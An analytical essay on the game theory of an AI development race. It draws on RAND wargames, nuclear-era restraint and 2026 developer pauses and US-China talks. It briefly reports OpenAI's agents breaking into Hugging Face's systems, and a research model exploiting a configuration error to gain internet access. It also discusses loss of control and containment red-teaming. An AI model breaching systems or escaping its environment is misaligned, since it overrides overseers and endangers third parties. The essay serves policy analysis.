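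A country would not need factories to launch a cyberattack. According to The Washington Times (2025), Jim Mitre of RAND told a US Senate committee that AGI might enable "a splendid first cyber strike" that would disable the enemy's ability to retaliate in kind. But a country that had lost its cyber forces could still have nuclear weapons. Against a nuclear-armed rival, the advantage would be decisive only if AI could also neutralise those weapons, for instance by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making a missile defence that let nothing through. Some analysts fear that AI could do this, but Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others think that espionage would soon give the loser the same technology.

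Much of the dispute about how bad defeat would be depends on a technical question that nobody can yet answer. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents a debate over whether AGI would transform the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. If it mainly spread them, coming second would be less harmful, but both rivals would face more danger from third parties, which would increase their losses from a catastrophe.

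Governments will act on what they believe about the advantage of leading in AI, whether or not they are right. Donald Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a disarming first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. A mistaken belief that the lead is decisive can therefore create a danger that the technology itself would not.

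### What the size of the prize does to the argument

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that officials might accept a large risk of ruin rather than fall behind a rival. Officials could do so even if they think ruin is worse than defeat. Suppose an official is sure that holding back means a safe victory for the rival, while racing carries a 20% risk of ruin and otherwise an even chance of victory or defeat. If victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and ruin −*c*, racing is worth 0.4 − 0.2*c*, so the official should race whenever *c* is below 2. At *c* = 1.9, the official should race despite thinking ruin is nearly twice as far below defeat as defeat is below victory. The official races because holding back seems certain to mean defeat, so good evidence that the rival was holding back could change the decision without changing anyone's values.

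In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build advanced AI is self-defeating because the power that makes the AI attractive also makes the race dangerous. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a motive to attack before that happens, and whoever controls such an AI could use it to seize power at home.

The running example shows what this argument needs. A lone racer there wins 80% of the contests that end safely, compared with 50% if both sides restrain. A side with a restrained rival should therefore hold back if racing would bring a risk of shared ruin above

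0.3 / (0.8 + *c*).

At *c* = 1 this limit is about 17%. If victory turns out to be worth so much more than anyone thought that the gap between winning and losing doubles, the catastrophe cost falls to 0.5 and the limit rises to about 23%. The risk needed to deter racing is then six percentage points higher, and Katzke and Futerman's argument succeeds if the added danger of war raises the risk by at least that much.

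Making victory more valuable can raise the limit only towards 37.5%, because it can push *c* down only towards zero. Above that level of risk, racing against a restrained rival is not justified, however valuable victory is. The argument is weaker if the gap widens because defeat becomes worse, since *c* can then fall below zero. It also has little bearing on a rival that is already racing, because much of the danger is then present whatever a side does.

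Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first grant that AGI would be decisive and argue that a race would still be too dangerous, then argue that the advantage may be smaller than advocates of racing suppose. In a footnote, they observe that losing would be much less frightening without a decisive advantage, because the winner could not dominate all the other nations together and these might catch up in time. Suppose the catastrophe cost is 0.5, and defeat becomes less bad by a quarter of the gap between victory and defeat. That gap shrinks from 1 to 0.75, while the gap between defeat and ruin grows from 0.5 to 0.75. The two gaps are now equal, so the catastrophe cost rises to 1, which turns the running example from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

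The two arguments against racing partly conflict, however, because the danger of preventive war depends on states believing that AGI is decisive. Persuading them that it isn't would remove much of that danger. Either the prize is enormous and rivals have reason to fight over it, or it is modest and less worth a gamble. Racing looks worse in both cases than its advocates claim, but it could still be the better choice if the risk of losing control were low.

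Their point about timing is harder to answer. The dangers they list could arise long after someone builds the first AGI, so a winner that avoided disaster during the race would still have to keep its systems under control. Most models of the race include no danger after a safe victory, so they overstate the value of winning if danger remains.

### How officials reason in exercises

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises show how people in or near government use these beliefs. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders play the senior officials on the National Security Council and recommend a response to the president in an invented crisis. RAND's Rich Girven describes 52 two-hour sessions based on nine crises, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a session. The number of sessions has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.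 In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report staging one of the crises, a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, four times.

"Two Moonshots" is the exercise most directly relevant to a race. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of it. Players first learn from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks for direct government support.

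Players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players' views of that advantage also influenced how seriously they considered options that would help American developers but might destabilise relations with China in a crisis. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or counter China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

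The models predict this pattern, but it does not show that the beliefs caused the advice. Predd and colleagues did not assign beliefs to players at random, and someone who already favoured a hard line towards China might well find it easier to believe in a first-mover advantage. They also do not say in their summary how many players took each view.

The scenario pushes players toward racing because it opens with a rival that has decided to race. In the running example, racing is the best reply to a racing rival whenever the loss from catastrophe is below 1.9, so even a player with a considerable fear of catastrophe could reasonably advise it. The players who wanted an understanding with China hoped to change what both sides did, not to have the United States stop alone. A version in which China offered to pause would better test whether players saw the race as a stag hunt or a prisoner's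 dilemma.

Players also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI gave a lasting first-mover advantage, which in effect meant learning the payoffs before choosing a move.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on a longer-running exercise, Intelligence Rising, in which players explore possible futures for AI. Facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years reported that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risk. These are the facilitators' impressions, and the game's rules partly determine how dangerous a race becomes. Their reports are therefore better evidence of how players behave once they accept that a race is dangerous than of whether races are dangerous.

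### Placing these beliefs on the scale of *c*

The highest risk of ruin a person would accept for a better chance of winning implies a catastrophe cost, but calculating it requires knowing how much the chance improves. The table shows this cost for two cases. In the first, which is the running example, racing raises the chance of winning from 50% to 80% if the contest ends safely. In the second, racing raises that chance from 0% to 50%. Both cases assume that holding back carries no risk of ruin.

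| Highest acceptable risk | Implied *c*, from 50% to 80% | Implied *c*, from certain defeat to an even contest |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29.2 | 49.5 |
| 5% | 5.2 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 0.7 | 2.0 |

The same figures show how bad ruin must be for a given risk to deter racing. If racing caused all of the 5% risk in the AI researchers' median estimate, a side whose rival held back would do the same only if its *c* was above 5.2. If racing caused all of the 16.2% risk in their mean estimate, a *c* just above 1 would be enough. A government with a *c* of 3 would therefore race if it relied on the median and hold back if it relied on the mean, although both summarise the same answers.

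Tkeshelashvili and colleagues came close to measuring the trade-off by asking practitioners how likely an AI-caused catastrophe was and how much risk they would accept. The press release describes the acceptable level as the limit for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. However, the practitioners disagreed widely about where the limit should be, and many declined to set one.

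Since 60% of the practitioners put the risk below 5%, some of that 61% must have had very low limits. If the people who answered both questions were typical of the whole sample, at least a fifth of them had limits below 5%. According to the table, a limit that low implies a catastrophe cost above 5, far into the range where restraint is dominant in the running example.

That inference is fragile. The odds of winning in the table are invented, and the practitioners were estimating the total risk up to 2050, some of which a slowdown might not remove. They were also estimating the risk of 10 million deaths rather than the ruin of both sides. Perhaps more important, all of them were American. The game also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be for the rival, which a survey of one side's officials can't measure.

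An adviser who cannot determine *c* may look for policies that do not depend on it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose giving priority to avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course development takes, and keeping as many long-term options open as possible. They do not present this as a way to win the race or to slow it.

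Asking about *c* directly would not be difficult. An interviewer could offer an official a choice between certain defeat and a gamble that ends in either victory or shared ruin, then vary the odds until the official found the two equally good. If the official was indifferent at an 80% chance of victory, their catastrophe cost would be 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. At 50% it would be 1, and an official who preferred the gamble however small the chance of victory would have a catastrophe cost of zero or less. The interviewer would have to describe defeat carefully, because one official might imagine a permanent dictatorship and another a few years of catching up, and their answers would not be comparable.

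## Restraint between nuclear rivals

The nuclear age provides a record of how some rival governments behaved when they faced both a shared danger and possible defeat, and surveys cannot settle how governments weigh the two. Cold War leaders faced the mixture of conflict and common interest that Schelling described. Three dangers from nuclear weapons threatened the side that built or used them as well as its enemy: fallout from tests, a collapse of the climate after a nuclear war, and the possibility, feared during the Second World War, that a single bomb might ignite the atmosphere. How closely each resembles a loss of control over AI depends on whether the harm was shared, whether restraint reduced it, and whether either side could see the other cheat.

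### Fallout and the test ban

Wind can carry radioactive debris from an open-air nuclear explosion across borders. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped fallout on a Japanese fishing boat. People thought the fallout had killed one fisherman and made several others ill, according to *The Limited Test Ban Treaty*. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, then called for an end to all testing.

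The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. By the time John F. Kennedy became president in 1961, the American military wanted to resume testing. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Department of Defense thought the pause was delaying weapons development and endangering national security. The Soviet Union began testing again later that year, and the United States followed.

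The two sides could not agree on how to check a complete ban. From abroad, a small underground explosion can look much like an earthquake. In an oral history from ADST (2016), an American participant recalled that the United States would accept no plan without the right to visit the site of a suspicious "wiggle on the seismograph". The Soviet Union regarded such visits as espionage. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* says that Moscow offered two or three inspections at most, and Washington wanted more.

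In June 1963, Kennedy pledged that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, a conditional commitment of the kind that Katzke and Futerman propose for AI. In July, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections but dropped his demand for a complete ban. He said a limited ban was feasible because it avoided the issue of inspections, the Arms Control Association reports. With underground tests left out, the negotiators reached an agreement in only 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

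The treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The text reproduced by Salem Press also prohibits them anywhere else if they spread radioactive debris beyond the responsible country's borders. Countries harmed by the debris could also use it as evidence of a breach, because they could collect and analyse it without entering Soviet or American territory.

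A hypothetical example shows why both sides could accept a partial ban, which allows only underground tests. Suppose a side gains 5 points from a round of tests and its rival loses 5. Fallout from one side's open-air tests takes 2 points from each side, while testing underground takes 3 from the tester. If both test in the open air, each gets −4. If both test underground, each gets −3, and if neither tests, each gets 0. A complete ban would be much better for both, but a side could gain 2 points by secretly testing underground. A side could also gain by breaking the partial ban, moving from −3 to −2, but its rival would detect the debris and could return to open-air tests, leaving both with −4.

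In this example, the treaty removes the shared harm without changing the military contest. The actual treaty similarly reduced fallout, but the historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, says it "did little to limit the superpower nuclear arms race". He credits it with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. France and China did not sign, as *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* notes, and both kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

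Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that underground tests by both superpowers sometimes released radioactive gases and particles that crossed borders. An understanding between the two governments spared both public criticism over possible breaches of the treaty they had signed. Detecting a violation leads to enforcement only if the other side wants to raise it, and both sides wanted to continue testing underground.

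### Nuclear winter

A large nuclear attack would set cities on fire. If the fires were intense enough, they would lift soot above the level where rain washes it out. Sunlight would then warm the soot and raise it higher, where it could stay for years. Less sunlight would reach the ground, so temperatures would drop and harvests would fail, even in countries far from the war.

Robock and Toon (2012) argued in *Self-assured destruction* that an attack by Russia or the United States on the other could be suicidal even after the arsenal reductions planned under New START. Robock went further in an interview (Conn, 2016, *Nuclear Winter with Alan Robock and Brian Toon*), saying that if the United States struck first and Russia did nothing, everybody in the United States would starve.

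If this is right, even a modest probability of nuclear winter should deter an attack. Suppose a government values victory at 1, continued peace at 0.5 and ruin at −*c*, and is sure that its first strike would disarm the enemy. If the strike has probability *q* of ruining the climate, attacking is worth 1 − *q* × (1 + *c*). The government should keep the peace if *q* is above 0.5/(1 + *c*), which is 25% at *c* = 1 and 5% at *c* = 9.

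Robock's claim about an unanswered strike is less certain than the general theory. He told Conn that a war between the two countries could produce 150 million tons of smoke, but that estimate includes smoke from targets in both. A one-sided attack would burn fewer cities. An attack meant to disarm the enemy would also hit missile silos, many of them in open country with little to burn. In the same interview, Robock's co-author Brian Toon asked who would bomb a rural area, but a planner trying to prevent retaliation might well do so.

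*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that studies largely agree that a large quantity of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but disagree about whether that much would rise so high. Robock says other groups obtained similar results with different climate models, but a climate model that starts from an assumed amount of smoke cannot settle this disagreement.

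At Congress's request, a National Academies committee reviewed the evidence in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). It found large uncertainties at every step, including what would burn in a modern city, whether separate fires would merge into firestorms and how much soot rain would remove. It also found that many earlier studies had assumed exchanges of tens of thousands of powerful warheads, which no longer reflect the world's stockpiles. Some had assumed that a country would fire its entire arsenal, when about half is more likely. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate how much cooling any particular war would cause.

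Positions in the dispute have often differed by institution. Ross observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe effects, while those at the American weapons laboratories usually doubt them, and he suspects the laboratories of protecting their interest in a first-strike capability. In the 1980s, Edward Teller of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory made the opposite accusation, calling the astronomer Carl Sagan a "propagandizer". But a 1983 Livermore study found that a nuclear exchange could "dramatically affect the atmosphere's temperature", according to the National Security Archive. A United Nations panel is due to publish a new assessment in 2027.

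### What nuclear winter did to policy

In *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), CIA analysts did not expect the theory of nuclear winter to change Soviet weapons policy by itself, because the evidence was not yet convincing and Soviet leaders saw no American response to the theory. They thought the Soviet Union was using it mainly as propaganda, to persuade Western publics that the United States had too many weapons. They admitted that they did not know what Soviet leaders privately believed.

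The second reason may seem odd, because a government that thought its own first strike would be suicidal should refrain from it whatever its rival did. But governments also keep nuclear weapons to deter attacks, so they may be reluctant to disarm alone even if they never intend to strike first. Baum (2015) describes the same conflict, in which disarming to prevent nuclear winter would undermine deterrence. He proposes "winter-safe deterrence", a force that could deter an attack without risking a climatic catastrophe.

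According to the CIA assessment, the Soviet Union could adapt without disarming by building more accurate weapons with smaller yields, using non-nuclear warheads against some targets, or choosing targets less likely to burn. The assessment suggests that large new food stockpiles might be an early sign that Soviet leaders were taking the danger seriously. It also notes that the harm might be unequal, because winds would carry smoke from Europe and North America to the Soviet Union before Soviet smoke reached the United States.

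Officials in Washington fitted the theory of nuclear winter into plans they already had. *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, the defence secretary's report to Congress (Weinberger, 1985), discusses the theory alongside deterrence, the modernisation of American forces and the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to intercept missiles. According to Knoblauch (2014), the historian Lawrence Badash concluded that the Reagan administration had used nuclear winter to argue for deterrence and missile defence, and that the theory had little effect on policy.

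Nuclear winter research may have had more influence on Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power after the intelligence assessment. Smithsonian Magazine reports that he mentioned Sagan as a major influence when he met Reagan in 1988. Robock believes the research helped both leaders end the arms race. But Gorbachev also had a failing economy and good reasons to cut military spending, and the historian Paul Rubinson, whose work Knoblauch reviews, treats nuclear winter as one cause among several. This record doesn't show whether Gorbachev would have acted differently without the research.

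### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, before the United States had built a nuclear bomb, Teller raised the possibility that a single bomb could destroy the world. The heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release more energy. If this energy heated the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere.

The physicist Hans Bethe found that the reaction would not sustain itself, because hot air would lose energy by radiation faster than fusion could replace it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 report for the Los Alamos laboratory, which had designed the bomb. They concluded that a self-propagating reaction was unlikely at any temperature, but recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

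Arthur Compton, who directed part of the bomb project, wrote in his 1956 memoir that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of humanity. In the terms used for an AI race, he put the catastrophe cost above zero. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. If stopping meant certain defeat and continuing meant an even chance of winning, that limit implies a catastrophe cost of about 167,000.

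It is unclear whether any calculation produced a probability to compare with this limit. Bethe later insisted that ignition was impossible, not just improbable. The physicists had compared two rates of energy flow, so the remaining danger was that they had misunderstood the physics. The 1954 test that contaminated the fishing boat shows how such a misunderstanding could happen. It was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected because they had overlooked the contribution of a form of lithium in the fuel. The philosopher Toby Ord has used this mistake to argue that such calculations were not reliable enough to stake humanity's future on.

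The work continued, and the first test took place in July 1945. The project's original justification, its leaders' fear of a German bomb, had weakened by then. Germany had decided in 1942 not to attempt an industrial-scale bomb programme, and it had surrendered two months before the test. American scientists had no way to propose a joint halt to their German counterparts, and neither side could have checked whether the other had stopped. The Americans went ahead after convincing themselves that the danger was negligible.

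### Comparison with an AI race

| Danger | Was the harm shared? | Could restraint reduce it? | Could a rival see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout from open-air tests | yes, but it did not ruin either side | yes, with every test avoided | yes, from the debris |
| Nuclear winter | yes, if enough soot rose | yes, by burning fewer cities | an attack, yes; war plans, no |
| Igniting the atmosphere | yes, completely | yes, if it had been possible | no |
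| Loss of control of AI | yes, by definition | probably, but nobody knows by how much | releases, yes; internal work, often not |

Nuclear deterrence works differently from all these dangers. According to a letter in Inference, mutual assured destruction means that each side can do unacceptable damage to the other even after suffering a first strike. The rival inflicts the punishment, and can make it more certain by hiding missiles in submarines. But the rival must still decide to retaliate, and an attacker might hope that it will not. An AI that escapes control could ruin its developer even if the rival did nothing, which makes loss of control more like nuclear winter.

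The risk of a shared catastrophe, such as nuclear winter or loss of control over AI, has a weakness as a deterrent because nobody can make it more credible by announcing it. A government can display its missiles to make retaliation more credible, but it cannot demonstrate a loss of control over AI without causing one. A leader who doubts the danger may therefore race, just as a leader who doubted the models of nuclear winter might have thought a first strike survivable.

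Under deterrence, neither superpower also had to attack merely to avoid being attacked, as long as its own forces could survive an attack. In an AI race, a side that holds back is still exposed to any accident its rival might cause, and may also lose the race. Tan's contrast between nuclear weapons and AGI rests partly on this difference.

A nuclear standoff also begins after both sides have the weapon. An AI race is closer to the situation of 1942, when a small group of physicists had to judge an untested danger in secret while believing that an enemy might be close behind. The physicists had equations for the process they feared, but AI developers have no comparable theory of when a system would escape control. It might do so before anyone noticed, so an agreement would have to work without a clear warning.

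The test ban succeeded because it covered the tests that other countries could detect, which were also the ones that harmed them. A similar AI agreement might restrict the release of powerful systems but not their development inside companies. But a system can be dangerous before its release, and a developer barred from releasing it might keep using it internally. Moving nuclear tests underground contained most of the fallout, whereas moving AI work out of sight could leave the shared danger in place and make it harder to detect.

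## Restraint and racing by AI developers and governments in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face. In September, a research model inside OpenAI exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. By mid-September, the heads of the largest American AI companies were calling for slower development. Two companies slowed down unilaterally for a time, several called for limits that would bind everyone, and the US president opposed any binding limit. These responses are some evidence of how rivals behave once they acknowledge a shared danger.

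### Slowing alone

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the September incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

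Anthropic announced a longer delay. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said that no incident had prompted the decision.

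Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes two further steps by Anthropic. The company has paused new frontier releases until it is better at detecting misuse. It also waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, though the rule exempts safety work.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
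| OpenAI | training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | ended on 1 October |
| Anthropic | pretraining of its next model | at least six weeks | continuing |
| Anthropic | general release of new frontier models | until it detects misuse better | continuing |
| Anthropic | use of each new frontier model to develop its successors | 14 days after training | standing rule |

No rival appears to have matched Anthropic's delay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft spoke in favour of limits or regulation around the time of Amodei's announcement. However, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, mentions no delay at any of the three.

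Anthropic has not stopped developing AI either. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company's smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of the delay. It also reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving AI capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. This transfer is closer than the delay to restraint as defined in models of a race, because it changes how the company divides its effort.

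Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. He estimates that these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and six weeks is 12% to 23% of a lead that size. The delay therefore hurts Anthropic's position against OpenAI and Google more than it hurts the United States' position against China.

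If rivals are racing, slowing down alone makes sense in a game of chicken or when restraint is dominant, which requires a catastrophe cost above 1.9 in the running example. A leader may have other reasons to slow down. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a leader with a comfortable advantage pauses at catastrophe costs that would leave equal rivals in a stag hunt. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader may slow down because it expects its rival to catch up and then keep to the same pace.

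But all these models treat restraint as an ongoing policy, and a pause of a few weeks sacrifices much less of a developer's chance of winning. Suppose a race carries a 20% risk of a loss of control, and a pause would cut one side's chance of winning, if the race ends safely, from 50% to 45%. At *c* = 1, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 3 percentage points, and even at *c* = 0, by about 9 points. A company that has just found a serious flaw in its containment might expect fixing it to lower the risk by that much, so an 11-day pause is weak evidence of how bad the company thinks a catastrophe would be.

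### Calls for a joint slowdown

Anthropic had earlier promised to slow down only if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's post on the blog Tech Trenches, describes how its writer dismissed this in June as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival would always refuse. A conditional promise can work between two sides in a stag hunt, but when many sides must all agree, any one of them can release the rest by refusing.

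Amodei set out a broader plan on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that companies had to slow the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the steps he proposed:

- Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
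- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, without letting China overtake them.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did. The other two depend on other parties.

The heads of rival companies answered within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and promised to admit evaluators on similar terms, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan.

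Such agreement is weak evidence that a company intends to slow down, because a company that planned to race would also want its rivals to hold back. In the running example, if a racer's rival switches from racing to restraint, the racer's payoff rises from 0.35 to 0.64 at *c* = 0 and from 0.05 to 0.44 at *c* = 1. A racer therefore gains by endorsing a slowdown as long as the endorsement makes its rivals more likely to hold back and does not bind the racer itself.

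Altman's promise about evaluators is more informative than his agreement, because evaluators inside OpenAI could notice if the company broke a commitment. They would also shorten the time a company can race in secret, which makes pacing easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It is less certain how much evaluators can establish. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported finding new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had repaired the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

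More than 1,300 computer scientists signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that, according to Fudenberg and Koh, urges the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Such tools for slowing down together would be most useful in a stag hunt, where mistrust is the obstacle to cooperation.

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement also needs penalties. Amodei moved towards this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build its own successors), and pacing of the frontier. Amodei wrote, according to Ya Libnan, that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

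The speed limit would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. If a generation of models took six months and the wait added its full length, development would take a third to a half longer. The real delay would be shorter, because people and older models could continue the research during the wait. Anthropic's own 14-day rule would add at most 8% to a six-month generation.

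OpenAI made a different proposal on the same day. Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. They warned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far enough beyond their understanding. If so, no developer could make the most advanced systems safe through its own work alone, and each company would depend on the others to observe the limits.

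### The Chinese rival in Amodei's plan

Some of Amodei's arguments reject assumptions that would make the race strictly competitive. He thinks it is wrong to treat building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the risk. He also denies that Anthropic's strategy is to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The company hopes to lead a "Race to the Top", in which its safety practices attract employees and customers and its rivals copy those practices.

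He still opposes a complete halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He is in something like a stag hunt with American companies, and wants assurance that they will slow down too. With China, he gives more weight to losing and wants to keep a lead as well as cooperate.

Slowing AI development and keeping the American lead over China are aims that limit each other. Amodei wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. But if the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, American companies that slowed down together would usually lose it before they had gained a year, unless Chinese development slowed as well. Amodei supports restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures to stop rivals from stealing or copying models. These policies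 could lengthen the lead, but they could also make it harder to persuade China to join a slowdown that would preserve its disadvantage.

The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, and that its example pulls other companies into both races. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field and that a company in second place can still influence its rivals' safety practices, though less strongly. The case for leading therefore depends on how much influence a company would lose by falling to second.

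### Refusing to slow

Donald Trump has opposed binding limits throughout. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). "SI", or "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI in general. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management.

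If he thinks the risk is small, racing is likely to be his best choice whatever the other side does, unless he also thinks a catastrophe would be enormously bad. In September he gave another reason, saying he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A leader who took the danger seriously could give the same reason in a prisoner's dilemma, or in a stag hunt if he expected China to race. Evidence about the danger might change the mind of someone who thinks the risk is small, but someone who fears losing the lead would need evidence about China's conduct or an agreement that China could not easily break.

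Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added a third reason, saying that American companies had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His argument resembles the belief that one's own AI is safe and the rival's is not. People who hold that belief have more reason to race as the danger grows. But Bessent was talking about deliberate attacks, and a lead in AI may be a better defence against those than against a loss of control.

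The government has objected to only some precautions. AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, and Amodei says the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. By early December, Congress had passed no new law in response to his first essay.

Google's conduct is harder to classify. Hassabis backed the call for a slower pace in September and endorsed a British proposal for a global pact on human control of AI in November, while Google released one frontier model after another. This fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company would welcome a binding agreement but keep racing until one existed. It would also fit a stag hunt in which Google doubted that its rivals would cooperate. But the releases alone do not show that Google was cutting its safety work, and the company may have considered its current systems safe enough to release while worrying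 about later ones.

### Talks between the United States and China

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that American and Chinese teams had discussed AI during trade consultations. Later that week, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington, and their governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and Beijing said "in November 2026".

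On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could make both sides safer without slowing either.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. But no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human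 control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but the other accounts of the meeting do not confirm it.

It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, so the leaders' conversation may have been the promised exchange. Accounts of the summit mention no separate session and no agreement to slow AI development. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

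The rivalry continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rules require licences for shipments to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, and that Beijing threatened countermeasures. Such controls slow a rival without slowing the country that imposes them, so a government might want them whether it planned to race or hoped to use a longer lead for safety work.

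The incident channel fits a mixed-motive game, since warnings would be useless in a purely zero-sum contest. But a channel requires little of either government, so it is not evidence that either would slow its AI development at all. Both may have valued it partly as a sign of good relations during difficult trade negotiations.

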